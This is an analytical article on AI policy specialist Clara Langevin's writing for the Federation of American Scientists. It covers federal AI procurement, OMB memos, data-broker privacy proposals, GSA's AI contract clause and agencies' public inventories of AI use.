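# Clara Langevin on Federal AI Policy and Standards

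## Who Clara Langevin is and how federal AI policy is made

Clara Langevin is a specialist in artificial intelligence policy. Her work in the United States concerns how the federal government buys AI, what it tells the public about the AI it uses, and what it asks of the companies that develop AI. She has written on these subjects for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan science policy organisation in Washington. Her few signed texts date from August 2024 to March 2025. During that period, a new president took office and his administration began rewriting many of the rules she discusses.

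### Career

Langevin came to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) from Brazil, where she led work on AI and machine learning for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Brazil, an affiliate of the World Economic Forum. According to her FAS staff page, *Clara Langevin*, her projects at the centre covered public purchasing of AI, AI in healthcare, and precision agriculture (farming that uses detailed data to manage each part of a field separately). She has a master's degree in public administration from Columbia University and also studied international affairs at the University of Washington.

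The purchasing work has the clearest link to what came later. The World Economic Forum had written a toolkit for governments called *AI Procurement in a Box*, and in 2021 the Brazilian centre tested it with two public buyers, São Paulo's metro company and the Hospital das Clínicas of the University of São Paulo. The organisers concluded in *Pilot*, the World Economic Forum's summary of the two trials, that public buyers need this kind of guidance. They also listed obstacles to using the toolkit in other countries, including a shortage of people with the skills to develop and deploy AI.

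The pilots were the centre's work, and how much of them was Langevin's is hard to say, but her name comes first on a May 2022 article about them. In *AI Procurement in a Box*, Langevin, Fassio and Pigot (2022) drew lessons from the two cases and argued that governments have to rethink how they buy AI, taking innovation, efficiency and ethics into account. Rafael Fassio was a state attorney in São Paulo and Julien Pigot an analyst at the centre. Langevin is also one of three contacts on a set of slides from the centre, which calls itself C4IR Brasil for short. The slides list problems including uncertainty about the purchasing process and about who carries the risk, departments whose computer systems do not work together, and badly organised data. Langevin later described a similar uncertainty among American officials and proposed a remedy copied from a Brazilian government website.

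Scientists founded FAS in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, and it now works across science and technology policy. As a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, it may lobby Congress only within limits and may not back candidates for office. Langevin joined its emerging technologies team as AI policy specialist.

She probably still holds that post in December 2026, but the evidence is thin. Her undated staff page describes her in the present tense. FAS does relabel people who leave. The Federation of American Scientists' *Oliver Stephenson* describes a colleague from the same inventory campaign as the "former" associate director for AI, and Langevin's page has no such label. The last dated text that gives her the title is an op-ed of 20 March 2025.

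### The signed record

A think tank cannot make an agency act, but it can write to the people who make decisions or to the public that watches them. Each form of writing has its own conventions about whose opinion it represents.

A policy memo is a proposal to officials, detailed enough to name which office should do what. Langevin's memo, *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition*, proposes a website to guide agencies through buying an AI system. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published it in a series for whoever took office in 2025. FAS lists the memo under Langevin's name, and the text refers to "the author of this memo" in the singular, so the argument can fairly be treated as hers. It also draws on her conversations with agency staff and vendors.

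Public comments are replies to a formal notice in which an agency asks for advice, either on a draft or on a list of questions. Langevin had a part in two. Titus and Langevin share the byline on *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), which responded to draft guidance for developers of powerful AI models. The second is the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII*. CAI is commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy, and PII is personally identifiable information. This comment has no byline, but it gives Langevin's address for questions and FAS lists it on her staff page, so she probably did much of the drafting, though others may have contributed. In both comments "we" means FAS. An agency writing a binding regulation must address the significant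 points that commenters raise, but neither of these notices was for a regulation, so neither agency had to respond.

A coalition letter shows little of any one person's views, because every organisation that signs has to accept the wording. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) asked the Trump administration to keep publishing detailed lists of the AI that agencies use. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) announced it on 6 March with 16 other signatories, from Mozilla to the National Fair Housing Alliance. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the letter went to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and Michael Kratsios, then the nominee to lead the White House science office. Langevin signed a short accompanying post, *The Federation of American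 Scientists Calls on OMB* (Langevin, 2025), but it also ends with "we", meaning the organisation.

Her op-ed is a better guide to her own views. Langevin (2025), in *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*, argued for the same cause on the website Tech Policy Press two weeks after the FAS post. She added that states and cities should step in if Washington cut back its lists, an appeal missing from the FAS post. Only a few posts on the social network Bluesky are more personal. Her profile there includes the line "all views are my own", and in February 2025 Langevin (2025) wrote that the second Trump administration was "shaping up to be very different from Trump I".

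An organisation endorses a bill to let members of Congress and the press know that it wants the bill to pass. In September 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2024) announced that three AI bills it supported had cleared a House committee, and quoted Langevin praising them. The decision to endorse them was FAS's. Press offices often draft the quotations they send out, so her three sentences are weaker evidence of her views than a page she signed.

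| Date | Text | Form | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | On draft guidance about misuse of AI models | Public comment | Joint: Titus and Langevin |
| 12 September 2024 | On three AI bills in the House | Bill endorsement | Institutional: Federation of American Scientists, quoting Langevin |
| Between the November 2024 election and the January 2025 inauguration | *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* | Policy memo | Sole: Langevin, for the Federation of American Scientists |
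| 16 December 2024 | On personal data that agencies buy | Public comment | Institutional: Federation of American Scientists, with Langevin as contact |
| 10 February 2025 | On AI policy in Trump's first term | Bluesky posts | Sole: Langevin |
| 6 March 2025 | On keeping the AI inventories | Coalition letter | Institutional: Federation of American Scientists and 16 others |
| 6 March 2025 | Post presenting that letter | Blog post | Sole byline: Langevin, for FAS |
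| 20 March 2025 | *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* | Op-ed | Sole: Langevin |

### From presidential order to agency practice

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Orders tend to be general, and a benefits office that wants to try a fraud detector will rarely learn from an order what it has to do first.

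OMB fills that gap with memoranda to the heads of agencies. A memo's number gives the fiscal year and a running count, so M-24-10 is the tenth of fiscal year 2024. Each agency then writes its own plan or policy. Finally, a contracting officer adds a requirement to a purchase, or a data team fills in a form about a system already in use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also governs purchases. Langevin's memo warns that this regulation may take years to reflect what agencies have learned. The memo also says that officials and vendors were unsure where a risk assessment belongs in the regulation's process.

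The comment on purchased data was one step in such a chain. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden named privacy risks that AI can make worse and told OMB to reduce them. OMB began by asking the public for advice, and the White House's *Protecting Privacy When Federal Agencies Use Commercially Available Information* (2024) announced the request in October. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) sent its answer on 16 December to Richard Revesz, who ran OMB's regulatory office. Five weeks later Donald Trump became president again and revoked the order, which broke the chain.

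The policies Langevin writes about go back to Trump's first term. In Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, Trump told agencies to use AI in a way that fosters public trust while protecting privacy and civil rights. OMB took 21 months to issue the resulting memo, M-21-06, on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector. For the government's own AI, Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, sets nine principles for agencies to follow and requires each of them to compile an AI use case inventory, a yearly list of the systems it uses.

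Congress then put the inventory into a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. FAS dates the statute to 2023, but Biden signed it in December 2022. Because a president cannot revoke a statute, agencies in 2025 would have to keep some sort of inventory whatever the White House decided, but how much detail it would contain was undecided.

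Order 14110, of October 2023, was much broader than either of Trump's. It dealt with private developers as well as agencies, and it handed out tasks with deadlines across the government. Two OMB memos matter most for Langevin's work:

- **M-24-10** (March 2024) covers the use of AI. OMB required agencies to manage the risks of systems that could affect people's rights or safety, and to report more about those systems in their inventories.
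- **M-24-18** (October 2024) covers buying. OMB told agencies to carry the same concern for rights and safety into their contracts and to keep the market competitive, as AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises it.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but the two memos stayed in force for the time being. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise them, so for the rest of the winter anyone with a stake in the old text had a reason to write to OMB. The civil liberties group ACLU (2025) sent Vought a letter on 6 March, the same day as the FAS coalition. Langevin's blog post and op-ed date from the same period, which partly explains why they mostly defend existing rules, whereas the memo from a few months earlier proposed something new.

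In early April, OMB issued two memos that replaced the Biden administration's safeguards, according to Law360's *OMB Issues Guidance On Agency Use, Purchasing Of AI*. M-25-21, on using AI, dropped the labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" for a single category, high-impact AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs agencies to update their AI policies, buy American-made AI as far as they can, and protect government data, according to PubKGroup's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a notice for contractors. Under the memo itself, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the rules would likely not cover an ordinary word processor that uses AI to correct spelling, but would likely cover one that an agency buys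 mainly for its AI.

M-25-21 was still in use when OMB compiled its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, which cites it as part of its legal basis. Military and intelligence agencies have had separate instructions since June 2026, when Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum calls for new policies on how those agencies acquire and use AI, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

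### NIST and voluntary guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has influence through the technical standards and guidance it writes, but Congress has given it no power to make AI companies comply. In July 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) mentioned this lack of regulatory authority alongside NIST's long record of working with industry, and clearly did not consider it a defect.

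NIST's main text on the subject is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern (settle who is responsible for risk), map (describe what a system is for and whom it could affect), measure (test and track the risks found) and manage (decide which risks to deal with first and how). The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the approach as "flexible and voluntary" while NIST was still drafting the framework.

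The AI Safety Institute was a newer body inside NIST, set up under Biden to test advanced AI and write guidance on it. More than 200 organisations, including FAS, joined its consortium. In July 2024 the institute published its first draft guidance, a 27-page document on how developers can keep others from misusing their models. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the task came from Order 14110. The draft, which Titus and Langevin commented on, built on the framework's four functions. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

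Voluntary guidance can become binding if a body with binding authority adopts it. OMB can tell agencies to follow a NIST document, and an agency can make compliance a condition of a contract. Langevin's purchasing memo asks officials to work out how to build the framework into federal procurement, where a company that ignored it could lose the sale.

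## Buying AI systems and personal data for government

### The purchasing memo

Federal agencies buy most things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers a purchase from planning to contract closeout. By late 2024 they also had a growing body of guidance on AI. Langevin's memo for the Federation of American Scientists starts with how poorly this guidance fit with the FAR, which left the agency staff and vendors she spoke to unsure when a risk assessment was due. The timing matters because there is little to assess before anyone has looked at products, and an assessment done after the contract is signed can no longer change what the agency asked for.

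*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), the OMB memo known as M-24-18, directed agencies to write their own procedures for reviewing planned AI purchases, including who takes part and which cases go to senior officials. The memo, dated 24 September 2024, gave agencies until 1 November to find every contract for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and until 1 December to bring those contracts into compliance.

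Langevin proposes starting with a working group to list every rule that affects AI purchases, including cybersecurity and data rules that don't mention AI. OMB's procurement policy office would lead the group, joined by the White House science office, the council of agencies' chief AI officers, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing. The group would note which rules carry deadlines, separate government-wide rules from those of a single agency, and look for gaps. Langevin would rather it filled gaps by clarifying existing rules or offering advice than by writing new mandates. Her examples of gaps are how to handle personal details in commercially available data, who owns data that passes between government and vendor, and how detailed a risk assessment needs to be.

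The group would then meet project leads, procurement officers, IT staff, vendors, academics and civil society groups to write non-binding guidance. They would discuss basic questions, such as who in an agency is responsible for an AI system's risks and what to tell the public at each stage, as well as when to work outside the FAR. An agency that wants to develop something new with outside researchers may be able to use an "other transaction", a more flexible agreement that the FAR doesn't govern.

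Officials would build the website only after that, with training from the Federal Acquisition Institute. Langevin wants the website open to the public so that small vendors can read the same instructions as large ones.

The design comes from Brazil's Public Procurement Platform for Innovation (CPIN), a site run by the country's development ministry and laid out like a city subway map. An official fills in a questionnaire, and the site recommends a procurement method, shown as a line on the map. Each stop on the line is a stage of the purchase, with its requirements and advice.

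A hypothetical benefits agency wants software that reads disability claims and recommends which to approve. Langevin leaves the working group to decide what each stop covers, but the stages that OMB set out a few months later in M-25-22 can supply the details.

The agency wants a finished product, so its questionnaire answers lead to an ordinary FAR line. At the first stop, it brings together staff from purchasing, IT, privacy, civil rights and other offices. They list likely risks and make a first judgement on whether the use is high-impact, which it is because the software's output would be a principal basis for deciding who gets benefits. Vendors then demonstrate their products in conditions close to the agency's own. In the solicitation, the agency tells bidders that the use is high-impact and which documents it will need from them for its impact assessment. Before choosing a winner,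 it tests the bids and checks for new risks.

The contract has to stop the vendor from training commercial models on claimants' non-public data without the agency's consent. It also has to let the agency keep testing the software, perhaps every quarter, on claims the vendor can't see. The software needs a security approval before launch. In the final stage, the agency arranges to get its data back in a usable form so that it can switch vendors.

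The official in this example assesses risk at least three times: when setting requirements, before picking a vendor and during the contract. So M-25-22 answers part of the question people had asked Langevin, although an official has to search a 13-page memo for the answer.

It is hard to judge how common the confusion was in 2024 because Langevin doesn't say how many people she spoke to or name their agencies. CPIN is a single foreign example, and her case for it rests largely on Brazil's federal audit court recognizing it in 2023 as an essential new asset. That recognition probably reassures officials whose purchases the court oversees, but the memo has no figures on how many officials use CPIN or whether their purchases go faster or better.

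An AI version would also need constant upkeep. The government has begun to overhaul the whole FAR, which Langevin expected to change slowly. Inside Government Contracts, a blog from the law firm Covington, describes a proposed rule that would rewrite the part on negotiated contracts. Officials would already have had to revise parts of a map finished in 2025.

### What OMB ordered instead

M-25-22 contains two orders to GSA that resemble parts of Langevin's platform. OMB gave GSA 100 days, until 12 July 2025, to plan the release of public guides to the ways of buying AI, with their benefits and drawbacks. GSA had 200 days, until 20 October, to build an online repository where agencies could share contract clauses, tools and the prices they had negotiated. Only executive branch agencies may use the repository. Keeping negotiated prices from vendors makes sense, but the restriction also removes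 some of the benefit to small firms that Langevin had in mind. M-24-18 had already required agencies to share information about AI purchases, so the overlap doesn't show that OMB took the idea from her.

It is unclear whether GSA met either deadline. A repository's usefulness also depends on what agencies put in it. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. It found that these agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. All four accepted its recommendation to start.

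Other parts of M-25-22 moved faster. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. A month before that date, the Justice Department already had working groups of privacy and other specialists reviewing its contract clauses, one of its lawyers told a conference covered by IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals.

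### What the contracts contain

Advice to officials does little for the public unless some of it ends up in the contract, and the evidence from the states is discouraging. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, two other FAS authors, Kim and Kesari (2026), classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, while 5.3% covered transparency, 3.0% cybersecurity, and about 2.4% fairness and accountability.

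Shares of provisions can mislead, because a contract may need only one good clause on bias testing. But 2.4% is about 90 provisions, so even if each were in a different contract, more than half of the 215 contracts had none.

Kim and Kesari also describe a real counterpart to the invented claims system. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency hired a company to build MiDAS, software that flagged suspected fraud. Over the next two years, it led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people. The article is inconsistent on the details, giving both 34,000 and 40,000 as the number accused and both $47 million and $52 million as the price. The contract had no meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits. It is uncertain whether such terms would have prevented the false accusations, since somebody at the agency would still have had to run the tests and act on the results.

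In a larger set of more than 600 state contracts, the average length was seven years, and more than four in five came through one shared purchasing platform. A weak template can therefore affect dozens of governments for years, which is a reason to work on the template itself as well as on a website for the people who use it.

GSA took that route for federal buyers in 2026. The first draft of its standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. The government would own everything it put into a system and everything the system produced, and vendors could not train models on either. Vendors could supply only American AI and could not block government requests on the basis of their own usage policies. They also had to make efforts to keep "ideological dogmas" out of a system's answers, a requirement that stems from a July 2025 executive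 order against "woke AI".

Critics thought GSA had put too much into one clause. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supported GSA's aims in *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* but predicted fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices. It asked for a short set of core terms on matters such as data and privacy, with the rest decided order by order. GSA (2026) published a revised draft on 17 June. The draft dropped the ban on refusing requests and applied only where a large language model handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

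GSA announced the final text of its AI contract clause on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation that officials can use before formal rulemaking. Vendors have seven days to report a change that makes a model materially more biased, less safe or less truthful, and the government can suspend use at any time. Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict.

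The response was mostly relief. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the text a significant improvement. GSA had replaced most of the language on ideology with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Anex-Ries warned that an official could still use that duty to put political pressure on a vendor.

The clause settles who owns the data, one of the gaps on Langevin's list, but only for language models. It wouldn't cover a claims system like MiDAS, which scored people without a language model. It also binds vendors more than officials, so a buyer who doesn't know when to assess risk will need guidance from another source.

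### Personal data from brokers

Another gap on that list was personal information in commercially available data, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) addressed in its December comment to OMB. Langevin and a colleague, Karinna Gerhardt, signed the letter.

When Revesz announced OMB's request, he quoted a definition of commercially available information that includes any data about people or their devices that is sold, leased or licensed to the public, companies or governments. The comment paraphrases this as "publicly accessible" information, which is too narrow because the definition also covers a file that a broker sells only to police forces.

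Federal agencies buy personal data. The tax service subscribed to databases from the broker Venntel, whose location data came partly from gaming and weather apps, according to *Federal Acquisition of Commercially Available Information*, a comment on the same OMB request by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Immigration and border agencies spent millions of dollars buying location data without a warrant. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers personal information that agencies collect themselves, but the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that no explicit guidance governed data from third parties.

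The comment worries, with good reason, that anonymity gives little protection, but it cites the wrong source for its evidence. It credits a 2017 Georgetown report with the finding that 15 attributes are enough to re-identify 99.98% of individuals. The number comes from a 2019 paper in *Nature Communications* by Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who used a statistical model to estimate how many Americans someone could correctly re-identify from 15 attributes, all of them demographic.

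The FAS comment first proposes that FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approve data brokers that sell to agencies. FedRAMP already checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them, with the help of outside auditors. FAS modeled the paperwork on Ag Data Transparent, a voluntary seal for companies that handle farmers' data. A company submits its contracts and answers 11 questions, and an outside administrator checks that the answers match the contracts. A data broker would have to state where its data came from, who owns it, whether people agreed to its sale and whether they can have it deleted. For data that will go into AI systems, the broker would also state which datasets it had combined and how it had removed identities.

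FedRAMP's advantage over a voluntary seal is that it can refuse approval with some force. Its record is less encouraging. The Foundation for American Innovation describes "years of sponsor friction, delay, and process burden" before the programme moved to faster methods. Security auditors also may not be the right people to judge whether a weather app user meant to agree to the sale of her location data.

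The second proposal concerns privacy impact assessments. Since 2002, agencies have had to write one before they start collecting identifiable information electronically from ten or more people. In guidance from 2003, OMB tells them to update it when new privacy risks appear, such as when they add purchased data to an existing system. Many agencies update late or not at all, according to a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that FAS cites. FAS therefore asked for a review at least every three years, and for assessments that name the seller and describe the contract and licence. A May 2024 framework already required intelligence agencies to record the source of sensitive data they purchased.

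The comment mistakenly cites Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a precedent for the three-year term. Article 35 contains no three-year interval. Paragraph 11 calls for a review where necessary, and at least when the risk from the processing changes, which is close to the American rule that FAS found too loose.

A fixed date would still make lateness easier to spot, so the proposal doesn't need the European example. Enforcement is the harder problem, because an agency that ignores the current requirement could also ignore a deadline. POGO cites an inspector general's report that found the Department of Homeland Security had systemically failed to follow its own policies on these assessments.

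### Privacy-enhancing technologies

FAS's third proposal was for OMB to find out which agencies use privacy-enhancing technologies and to use experts from the US Digital Service to help the others. Langevin's purchasing memo also called for the Digital Service to help build the website it proposed. On his first day back in office, Trump renamed the service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for his cost-cutting drive, which left both proposals without the agency they relied on.

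The comment's main example of these technologies is differential privacy, which the Census Bureau uses to protect its published statistics. The idea is to add random noise, so that the result of an analysis barely depends on any one person's data. In the standard definition, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

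Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, so a result is almost equally likely with either dataset. A larger ε means weaker protection.

Suppose an agency asks 1,000 people whether they take a certain medicine. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. Someone who takes the medicine will say yes with probability 3/4, and someone who doesn't will say yes with probability 1/4. Changing one person's true answer can therefore make any reply at most three times as likely, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

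A single yes now proves little, but the agency can still estimate how many people take the medicine. If 200 people do, it should get about 350 yeses. It subtracts the 250 that the second coin toss produces on average, then doubles the remaining 100 to reach 200. The estimate will typically be off by about 27, because the coin tosses that protect people's privacy also add random error.

Adding noise works well for statistics that an agency publishes or shares. It protects people much less when an agency has already bought their location data, because the agency holds the raw records. An immigration officer looking for one person wants the detail that the noise would hide.

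### Requiring a warrant

POGO wanted OMB to bar agencies from buying such data for law enforcement without a court order. Under its proposal, other agencies could buy the data only after a privacy and civil liberties review, and each agency would report its purchases to Congress every year, listing each contract. In POGO's view, police who pay a broker for records that would otherwise require a warrant are evading the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

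Defenders of these purchases usually argue that police may buy what any company can buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant when police compel a phone company to hand over a week of a customer's location records, but it did not rule on purchases.

The two comments agree on much, including that the public should know what agencies buy. FAS also calls warrantless location tracking a constitutional concern, but none of its three proposals would stop it. A broker could describe its sources honestly, pass the FedRAMP review and be named in a privacy assessment, and an agency could then buy a person's movements from it without a warrant. Official approval might even make such purchases look more respectable. FAS's approach makes more sense for uses such as health research, where nobody would seek a warrant and the main questions are where the data came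 from and how well the agency protects it.

Congress came close to POGO's position with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal records. The House passed it in spring 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate did not, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The executive order behind OMB's request was revoked the same month.

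The purchasing rules of 2025 and 2026 set no conditions for buying somebody's location history from a broker. M-25-22 requires agencies to involve their privacy officials early when they buy an AI system that will handle personal information. GSA's clause protects the data that the government gives to a language model.

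## Reporting to the public how agencies use AI

With some exceptions, anyone can look up the AI systems a federal agency uses in its AI use case inventory. A person whose benefits depend partly on one of these systems can find it there, but will rarely see the agency's contract for it. The Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories but lets OMB decide what agencies include in them. In March 2025, Langevin and FAS sought to defend the amount of detail in the inventories.

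### What an entry records

Each entry is a row in a spreadsheet. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), the number of columns an agency had to fill in depended on how far along the system was and whether it could affect people's rights or safety.

Every entry listed the system's purpose, expected benefits, outputs and stage of development. For systems further along, the agency added the contract number, the agency data used to train or test the model, whether the system handled personal information, and which demographic variables it used as inputs. Some questions, such as how long the team had waited for its developer tools, were of little interest to anyone outside government.

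The columns most useful to the public applied only to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. Officials had to state whether they had tested the system in real conditions, whether anyone independent had evaluated it, and whether it could take a significant action with no human directly involved. They had to explain how they told people that AI was in use and what they had done about differences in how the system performed across demographic groups. OMB also asked whether people could appeal an outcome and whether they could opt out and deal with a human.

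These answers also served as a compliance report. Under M-24-10, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put minimum safeguards in place for such systems or stop using them. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive individual safeguards with a written justification. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the number of columns rose from 17 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, according to *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024), a post by the department's chief AI officer.

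The exemptions are broad. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies publish no individual entries, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most research. Agencies may also withhold details that freedom-of-information law exempts from disclosure, but OMB told them that avoiding embarrassment or hiding inefficiency is not a valid reason to withhold an entry.

### The campaign of March 2025

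In the letter of 6 March, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) and its 16 co-signers asked OMB to keep the inventories "at their current level of detail". They argued that this would let lawmakers, companies and the public check how agencies used AI and spent money on it. Agencies could also learn which uses succeeded and watch the ones that might cause harm, and vendors could see what the government needed and design products to match.

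The argument about accountability has the best evidence, since outsiders do use the lists. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, for example, examines 60 uses of AI at the tax service and argues that a human should review any AI output before it leads to a penalty. The argument about vendors is plausible too. The argument about learning what works is the weakest, because OMB asks agencies for the benefits they expect but has no column for results. A reader can see that an agency has retired a system but not why.

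The signatories presented their request as a continuation of Trump's own policy. They quoted his 2019 order on public trust and a line from M-21-06 about transparency, and they pointed out that his 2020 order had created the inventories. This was a sensible way to address a new Trump administration, but the first-term orders justify only having inventories. Most of the detail the letter asked OMB to keep came from the Biden administration.

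*The Federation of American Scientists Calls on OMB* (Langevin, 2025), the post that accompanied the letter, made the same case more briefly and added figures from DHS. Two weeks later, in her op-ed, Langevin connected the argument to Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). An official at GSA reportedly planned to gather all government contracts in one database and use AI to look for cuts. Without documentation, she argued, nobody could tell whether such a system was wrongly marking valuable contracts for cancellation.

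That was a reasonable worry, but the inventories have done little to address it. The 2023 to 2025 inventories do not account for AI that agencies deployed through DOGE, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

### The veteran and the fraud model

Langevin opens the op-ed by asking readers to imagine being a veteran whose monthly payment from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has not arrived. After hours on hold, the veteran learns that an AI system mistook a change of bank details for fraud. The example is hypothetical, and Langevin cites no case in which the system stopped a real veteran's payment. But the system is real, and the VA listed it in its inventory as the Payment Redirect Fraud model. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), a summary by the federal chief information officer, also mentions the VA's use of AI to catch fraudulent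 changes to direct deposits.

This veteran could use the entry to confirm that the model exists and what it is for. If the VA had classed it as rights-impacting, she could also see whether the department had tested it and whether it had an appeal process. But the question about appeals is multiple choice, and OMB did not ask agencies to say where to send an appeal or how long one takes. OMB also did not ask how often a system is wrong, so she couldn't tell whether her case was a rare mistake, and she couldn't learn from any list of systems why the model had picked her out.

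Langevin writes that without transparency Americans "have no way to challenge wrongful decisions". That goes too far, since a veteran can dispute a missing payment without knowing that software was involved. In Langevin's own story, the veteran learns about the AI from the phone call. An inventory of AI uses can show whether an agency offers an appeal, but it can't create a right to one.

Martorana reported that nearly half of rights-impacting uses had an appeal process, an opt-out or both, which means agencies reported neither for more than half. Outsiders could hardly have known that without the inventories. The inventories are probably more useful to the veteran's lawyer, or to a congressional aide looking for a pattern, than to the veteran herself.

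### Checking the campaign's numbers

The letter, the post and the op-ed all put the 2024 total at more than 1,700 uses, "a 200% increase" on the year before, which would mean the number had tripled. Brookings counts 710 uses in 2023, and agencies had reported 1,757 by the end of 2024, about two and a half times as many (a 147% increase). Martorana wrote only that use had "more than doubled".

The 200% figure does fit a later count. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses by 23 January 2025, six weeks before the letter, and that total is almost exactly 200% higher than 710. FAS may have paired an old total with a new percentage, or it may have turned "more than doubled" into 200%. The newer total would have supported its argument better.

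Some of the increase came from better reporting. The DHS list grew from 67 uses to 158 active ones, partly because officials searched for systems they had missed, although they also removed entries that weren't AI and ideas that had not progressed. In GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), Congress's auditors compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that the total number of uses had nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110.

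Langevin wrote in the op-ed that DHS had flagged 29 high-risk systems and documented mitigation for 24, "ensuring they wouldn't inadvertently harm" people. Hysen claimed only that DHS had 39 such systems, that 29 were in operation, and that 24 of those 29 met the minimum practices. Meeting those practices should make harm less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that no one will be harmed.

OMB gave DHS until 1 December 2025 to bring the other five into line, because the department still needed information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. Four of them belonged to Customs and Border Protection:

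- a translation app for informal conversations
- a body scanner for pedestrians
- Babel and Fivecast ONYX, which search social media and other open sources for information on people whom officers have already singled out

Investigators elsewhere in DHS used the fifth to pick out faces in video evidence.

Hysen expected DHS to drop ONYX during 2025 for lack of money. Babel was still in use when DHS updated its list on 30 April 2025, according to the American Immigration Council. By then OMB had replaced M-24-10 and given agencies a new deadline of 3 April 2026, so the December date probably no longer had much force. It is unclear whether the systems DHS kept ever met the original requirements.

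Another DHS system offers some support for Langevin's claim that transparency gives agencies a reason to fix their AI. Hurricane Score estimates the risk that someone released from immigration detention will fail to comply with monitoring. During the 2024 review, officials found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not tested it enough for bias. They ran the tests and found that its accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. The public was interested in the system, but ICE was probably under more pressure from the rule that it had to comply by 1 December or shut the system down.

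### What OMB kept and what it dropped

OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to keep updating their inventories of AI uses. Unlike in earlier years, OMB did not publish the detailed instructions that followed. FedScoop obtained a copy, as it explained in *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

The table compares the 2024 questions with those in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

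| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for riskier systems | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Continued monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Process for appeals | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people that AI is in use | Yes | No |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Yes | No |
| Steps against gaps between demographic groups | Yes | No |
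| Significant action without direct human involvement | Yes | No |
| Vendor's name | No, only the contract number | Yes |
| Training for operators, and a fail-safe | No | Yes |

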